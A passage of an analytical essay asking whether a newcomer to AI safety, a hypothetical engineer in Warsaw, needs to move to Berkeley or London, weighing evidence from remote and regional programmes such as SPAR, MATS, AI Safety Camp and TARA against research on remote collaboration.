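BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term. If that were true of all 10,000 students, about 2,500 people would have found such roles, more than twice the estimated headcount of the whole AI safety field in 2025. BlueDot's biosecurity teaching and the field's growth since then may explain some of the gap, but BlueDot is probably also counting many jobs outside AI safety organisations.

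Hackathons take less time. Apart Research (2025) runs short research contests that people can join from anywhere. By November 2025 it had held 45, with more than 5,000 participants. It reports 30 job placements, or fewer than one for every 150 participants. However, Apart also picks promising people for further support, including a fellowship that had taken 105 people and led to 22 peer-reviewed papers. If all 30 placements were fellows, more than a quarter of the fellows found jobs. So a weekend project is unlikely to get the engineer hired, but it could get her into a programme that helps more.

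### Remote research with a mentor

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is the largest programme of this kind. Participants work part-time on a mentor's project for three months, usually 5 to 20 hours a week, so the engineer could keep her job. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

SPAR belongs to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. That is about one in 12, a somewhat higher acceptance rate than at MATS.

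Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each result. Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for, but SPAR alone had more than 160 participants in spring 2025, so most participants evidently hadn't got such a job. Some were students who weren't looking for one.

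There is better evidence on AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams around a research mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024, examined the careers of 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 published their first work on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It estimated that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

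The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment, and Arb's co-founder was one of the alumni who said the camp had been pivotal. But the main estimate comes from looking people up, which is better than relying on whoever answers a survey. Arb didn't compare the online camps with in-person ones.

Online camps can also create lasting contacts. The typical respondent to Arb's survey had been in touch with five other participants since the camp, though only 24 people answered, about a tenth of all alumni. Some people who start online do end up in the hubs. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an employee of London-based Apollo Research says the online sixth camp brought them into the field, and that five colleagues were also AI Safety Camp alumni.

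Nobody knows how many alumni of AI safety talent programmes would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Apart and MATS. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. So even if alumni of in-person programmes do better than alumni of remote ones, that doesn't show that in-person programmes work better.

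### Can a remote mentor vouch for you?

A remote mentor can see a lot of what employers care about. SPAR (2025) lists mentors from Redwood Research, MIRI and the interpretability company Goodfire. After three months, such a mentor would know whether the engineer writes good code, finishes what she starts and responds well to criticism.

But the mentor would have less of her work to judge than a mentor at MATS would. Thirteen weeks of SPAR at 5 to 20 hours a week comes to 65 to 260 hours, compared with 480 in a 12-week, full-time fellowship. Fewer people could also vouch for her, because she would have no one at the next desk to see her work, as Ines did.

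Kairos wants endorsements to reach more organisations. It says many training organisations have no good way to tell each other about promising people, so it is building Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that employers can search. Kairos is testing it with several American organisations. People will be able to see everything in their own profiles, add to them or opt out.

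This could help the engineer a lot, because an employer might find her without knowing her mentor, but it won't help people no programme has accepted. A lukewarm assessment would also reach more employers, though she could at least read it, whereas she can't hear what two researchers say about her on the phone.

Online events can introduce her to employers too. In May 2025, SPAR held a virtual demo day and career fair with organisations including METR, MATS and Constellation. Anyone could attend without a visa or a plane ticket. It ran from 7 to 11:30 p.m. in Warsaw, which is manageable, but from 10:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Bangalore.

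Effective altruists also hold some EAGx conferences entirely online. Scheduled one-to-one meetings probably work almost as well on video, but chance meetings over lunch are harder to reproduce.

### The MATS extension

MATS offers the closest thing to a comparison between remote work and the hubs, because fellows who get an extension after the main programme can choose where to work. MATS reviewed its April to July 2024 extension, for which it accepted 36 of 50 applicants. About 45% worked from LISA in London, 11% from FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% remotely. The remote fellows mostly gave visa or personal reasons for their choice. Some lived in the United States but preferred not to work in Berkeley.

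The difference between the groups was smaller than it sounds, because only 58% of the fellows who signed up for LISA came in regularly. Another 25% came less often, and 17% hardly ever came.

About three-quarters of the 36 fellows published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS didn't report whether remote fellows did better or worse than office fellows, and the groups were too small for a comparison to show much. Even if 15 of the 20 office fellows had published and only eight of the 16 remote ones, the difference could easily have been chance.

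The evidence on jobs is even weaker because it comes from 18 people. Five months after the extension, 11 of them worked full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. MATS had arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London office, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had managed it, so being near such a company was evidently not enough. Fellows also suggested that MATS do more to help remote participants make connections.

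MATS's 2025 alumni survey includes three later extension groups. In the first, 10 of 12 respondents had published something, as had 15 of 20 in the next and 6 of 18 in the latest, who had had less time to publish. MATS doesn't separate these results by location either.

All the fellows in the extension had already completed MATS's mostly in-person, ten-week main programme. They had mentors who knew them and a project under way. Their results suggest that a few months together can be enough to support several months apart, but they can't show that someone can do without a hub altogether.

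MATS now seems to work on that assumption. For autumn 2026, it considered remote places in the main programme only for exceptional candidates, case by case. But fellows can do the extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months, from Berkeley, London or anywhere else. MATS wants people to be there in person at first mainly for the daily contact with other fellows and the wider field. Mentors need to meet their fellows for only about an hour a week, which they could do by video. This fits the alumni survey, in which more people gave high marks to their peers than to their mentorship.

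### Research on working at a distance

Randomised experiments suggest that video calls make it harder to come up with ideas. In a 2022 study by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, 602 people worked in pairs, either in the same room or by video. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for an ordinary product, such as a frisbee. Pairs in the same room produced an average of 16.8 ideas, of which judges rated 7.9 as creative. Pairs on video produced an average of 14.7 ideas, including 6.7 creative ones.

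Brucks and Levav found the same pattern among 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company with offices in five countries. Eye-tracking in the laboratory showed that people on video looked at their partner more and around the room less, and this narrower focus seemed to restrict their thinking. Yet video pairs were at least as good at choosing their best idea. A five-minute task with a frisbee is very different from months of research, but the engineer might be wise to plan a project in person and review the results by video.

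In 2023, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from about 28% to 22%. Members of distant teams also tended to collaborate more on technical work than on conceiving new ideas.

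The study was observational, and people may choose distant partners for less original work. An earlier study by Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente found that the disadvantage of distant teams had disappeared by the 2010s and then reversed, perhaps because the technology had improved. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the size of any disadvantage today is uncertain.

For a newcomer, the effect on learning probably matters more. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments on their code than those with teammates in the other building. This advantage mostly disappeared when everyone worked from home during the pandemic, which suggests sitting together had caused it.

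Sitting together also reduced the amount of code engineers wrote, especially senior engineers. Good supervisors are scarce in AI safety, and an office full of newcomers could take up a lot of their time. A remote mentor may therefore help more people but teach each of them less.

Hybrid work seems to do little harm. In an experiment published in 2024, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang followed 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Those who could work from home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. But they still saw their colleagues three days a week, much more often than a remote SPAR participant does.

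### Programmes outside the hubs

A local group can provide company and some of the learning without sending anyone abroad. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) tried this in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks, programmed in pairs and got help from a remote teacher. They used material from London's ARENA course, which takes five weeks full-time.

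Of the 21 people who started, 19 finished, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. On average, they guessed that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the material alone. People are bad at guessing such things, and those who have just enjoyed a course may overstate how much it helped. Participants had also paid a deposit of A$150, refundable only if they finished. Still, a 90% completion rate is impressive for a course that takes up every Saturday for three months.

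TARA cost about A$900 per participant, helped by volunteers and free rooms. By the time of its report, three participants had found part-time AI safety work and another had joined a research programme. The organisers admitted they hadn't done enough to connect participants with the field afterwards. They wanted to add guest talks and introductions to researchers, which a group in London could arrange much more easily.

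Other regional efforts are newer or shorter. Apart recently ran a hackathon with sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogotá hub* reports that 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of whom had never done AI safety research. The organiser had never been to a hackathon before. AI Safety México ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara and also let people join remotely, to reach people who would have been excluded by an event in one city.

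In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa helped run a fellowship on how AI systems can cooperate. Its director, Leo Hyams, says in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* that the fellowship proved Cape Town could host world-class programmes. He has an interest in saying so, but the fellows produced research without first having to get into Britain or America.

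The engineer could also go to a nearby EAGx conference or ML4Good bootcamp. Prague may be the most useful regional centre for her. Around 2020, CFAR ran several workshops a year there and trained a group of Czech instructors. As an EU citizen, she could move to Prague without a visa.

A group of effective altruists built a temporary hub in Da Nang, Vietnam. One resident, who had always struggled with one-to-ones at conferences, writes in *Why more EAs should move to Vietnam* that trust there grew out of many small moments, such as seeing how people react when their code fails. After three weeks, the resident says, you know whether you would want to work with someone. The resident also paid less for food and housing together than for housing alone elsewhere.

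This supports the idea that people come to trust each other by living and working side by side, and that they can do it far from California. However, few people who hire for AI safety live in Da Nang. The engineer might find a collaborator or co-founder there, but the residents' praise would mean less to an employer who had never heard of them. The author enjoyed the hub but thinks most effective altruist organisations should work remotely, because it helps them attract talented people.

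### Do people stay where they trained?

There seem to be no published figures on how many alumni of regional programmes find work locally, work remotely or move. The few accounts available suggest local jobs are scarce. In a survey of 16 fellows at the end of the 2024 MATS extension, between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location. They mentioned the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area and the lack of research communities and remote jobs in places such as India.

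Some organisations, such as Kairos, hire people to work remotely. Kairos brings its staff together three times a year. It advertised senior jobs at $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. The extra pay may only reflect Californian rents, but it also removes some of the financial reason to live elsewhere.

Local groups can resent it when members move away. An organiser in Edinburgh described an undercurrent of feeling that Oxford was "taking" the local effective altruism group's best members, but came to think this was tribal. The group hears about the work of members who stay because they come to meetings every month, but it never sees what people who leave achieve elsewhere. The organiser suggested keeping in touch with those who leave and inviting them back to give talks.

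An organiser in Brisbane, who knew of no AI safety organisations in Australia at the time, openly told members that leaving was reasonable, and nobody objected. The organiser planned for departures as student groups do, by preparing other people to take over.

A departure can even help the people left behind. If a member of a Warsaw group joined Apollo Research, the engineer would have a contact in London who knew her work, which might help her more than another regular at meetings. But this works only if the person stays in touch and the group survives long enough to produce the next candidate. A small group that loses its only organiser may stop meeting.

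### Should a newcomer move?

The case for one dense centre is strongest for jobs and new projects. *Location Discussion Takeaways* is by a MIRI employee who considered in 2020 whether the rationalist community should leave the Bay Area. The author and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, which they could do only because so many were close together. Habryka also thought he would probably not have relaunched LessWrong without knowing one of his collaborators socially.

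A large city also makes it easier to leave an employer. A programmer who falls out with an AI safety employer in the Bay Area can take another technology job without moving. In a rural community built around one institute, she would have nowhere else to work. When MIRI was considering a move to rural New Hampshire, one writer and some housemates could think of only five people who would follow it.

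The author recommended staying in the Bay Area, despite disliking it more than most rationalists there did. That makes the advice more believable, but it predates London's AI safety offices. The author also wanted the community to support smaller hubs such as Prague, and acknowledged that local groups might have been stronger if Berkeley hadn't drawn people away.

A 2022 essay proposed moving the centre of American effective altruism from the Bay Area to the East Coast, which has more leading universities and is closer to policymakers. But its author accepted that people working on AI might be best off in California, so the essay does little to change the advice for AI safety researchers. Critics replied that organisations gain a lot from being near funders and each other, and that getting everyone to move at once would be very hard.

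One reader preferred Boston because its social and professional life was less hierarchical. In the Bay Area, the reader saw a clear line between people who could use the top offices and everyone else. But the reader expected the same divide to form in Boston if it became as busy. If so, moving the hub wouldn't end the informal gatekeeping that newcomers face.

Someone who helps run events at Lighthaven gave a different warning in a December 2025 essay. It describes a man, based on several real people, who has a wonderful weekend at a Berkeley conference and moves there. He then finds that half the people he met live elsewhere, the others have jobs and are often busy, and nobody provides lunch. Some people who move never become as involved as they had hoped, and leave with hard feelings.

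The organiser had a similar weekend in New York, noticed that the people they liked best came from Boston, and moved there instead. The organiser advises asking where your new friends live before you rent a flat. This is sensible for someone who wants friends but less helpful for someone who wants a job in AI safety, because Boston has far fewer employers in the field. She could still ask the people she would like to work with where they live.

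Moving before she has an offer or a fellowship would be a poor bet for the engineer, because she would pay hub rents and might still have no access to the offices. Moving for a job or a supervised programme makes much more sense, since she would have colleagues when she arrived.

### Short visits

People who run remote programmes increasingly combine them with short in-person stays. Kairos considers short residential workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to switch to it full-time. It planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people each. That makes about 180 places, compared with 6,000 applications to SPAR in a single round.

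BlueDot Impact has gone in the same direction. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and now runs in-person programmes for people who have decided to work in the field. At its *Context Week* in late summer 2026, 24 people spent four days at Lighthaven. They read and debated, discussed the field's organisations, and drafted career plans for others to criticise. This would teach the engineer some of the context that employers expect, without her having to pick it up at dinner parties.

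Both organisations know online teaching well, so their decision to add in-person programmes is some evidence that online teaching has limits. But Kairos doesn't publish the data behind its view of workshops. People who travel to a workshop may already be close to changing career, and the workshop may only lead them to decide sooner.

Kairos could test this fairly easily. If 60 equally suitable people applied for 30 places, it could choose among them by lottery and look up everyone's job a year later. If all of them had already finished a SPAR project, the comparison would show what a week in person adds to remote research. A single workshop would be too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so Kairos would need to combine the results of several.

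Researchers from the hubs could also travel to newcomers. *Location Discussion Takeaways* mentions a proposal for "residencies", in which staff of Bay Area organisations would spend a couple of months near a local group elsewhere. One researcher in Warsaw could get to know 20 people who would otherwise each need a flight and somewhere to stay. In countries whose citizens struggle to get American visas, a residency might be the only way for many of them to work beside someone from a hub. Residencies would take some of senior people's time, but they could do most of their normal job while away.

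If nobody comes to Warsaw, the engineer would probably do best to finish a SPAR project first and then spend a week or two near her mentor. By then she would have work to show and someone to introduce her. She could also use the visit to plan her next project, since planning seems to be the part of research that suffers most at a distance.
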